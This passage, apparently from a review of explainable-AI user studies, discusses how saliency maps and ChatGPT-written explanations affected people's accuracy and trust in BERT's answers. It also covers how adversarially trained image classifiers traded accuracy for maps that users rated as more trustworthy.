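People who saw integrated gradients judged the most answers correctly, and people without explanations did better than those who saw conservative LRP maps or human highlights. None of the differences in performance was significant, but some groups had as few as 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It gives no good evidence that saliency maps helped, and it doesn't support a general claim that they are worse than no explanation.

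A saliency map can support a wrong answer. In one example, BERT was asked which title Genghis Khan received posthumously, and it answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of "Khagan". Conservative LRP highlighted, among other words, "posthumously declared", which appears next to the wrong answer in the passage and echoes the question. A reader who checked only the highlights would find a match, but would need to read the whole passage to find the correct title two clauses earlier.

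Pafla and colleagues also tried explanations written by ChatGPT. They gave it the passage, the question and BERT's answer, and asked it to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. ChatGPT had no information about how BERT had reached the answer. People who saw these explanations also did worse than those who saw none, though the difference was again not significant. People who saw ChatGPT's explanations trusted the AI less than those who saw only the supporting sentences from the passage.

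The same risk would arise if a language model described a saliency map in words for lay readers. If the map highlighted a bird's head and the label was "house wren", the model could add a true fact about house wrens' heads that the classifier never used, and present it as the classifier's reason. A trial of whether such descriptions help would need to include wrong predictions and compare the descriptions with the same maps shown without words.

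### What ratings leave out

In several of these studies, people's ratings did not match their performance. FGNS made people better at judging classifications, but they found its examples no more helpful than similar examples, and their trust and satisfaction didn't change. In Pafla and colleagues' study, participants rated integrated gradients lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw them judged the most answers correctly. Across that study, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse, but half of the answers were wrong, which favoured sceptical participants.

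A study that collects only ratings can't detect such a mismatch. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, for example, 65 graduate students rated maps for sufficiency and trust. The paper's remedy changes the network itself through adversarial training, which concentrates the network's gradient maps on fewer pixels. But the maps may then change even when the network's output hardly does. To reduce this problem, the researchers added a step that slightly blurs the network's internal features in an early layer.

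The students found the maps from the smoothed networks more sufficient and more trustworthy. The table shows the percentage of ordinary test images that each kind of network classified correctly.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |

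On ImageNette, the smoothed network made about nine times as many errors as the ordinary one. It was 13.5% accurate on images altered to fool it, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary network, so it could still be the better choice where such attacks are likely. But on ordinary photographs, the maps that looked more trustworthy came from the less reliable network. We can't tell from the ratings whether the students would have noticed any of the extra errors.
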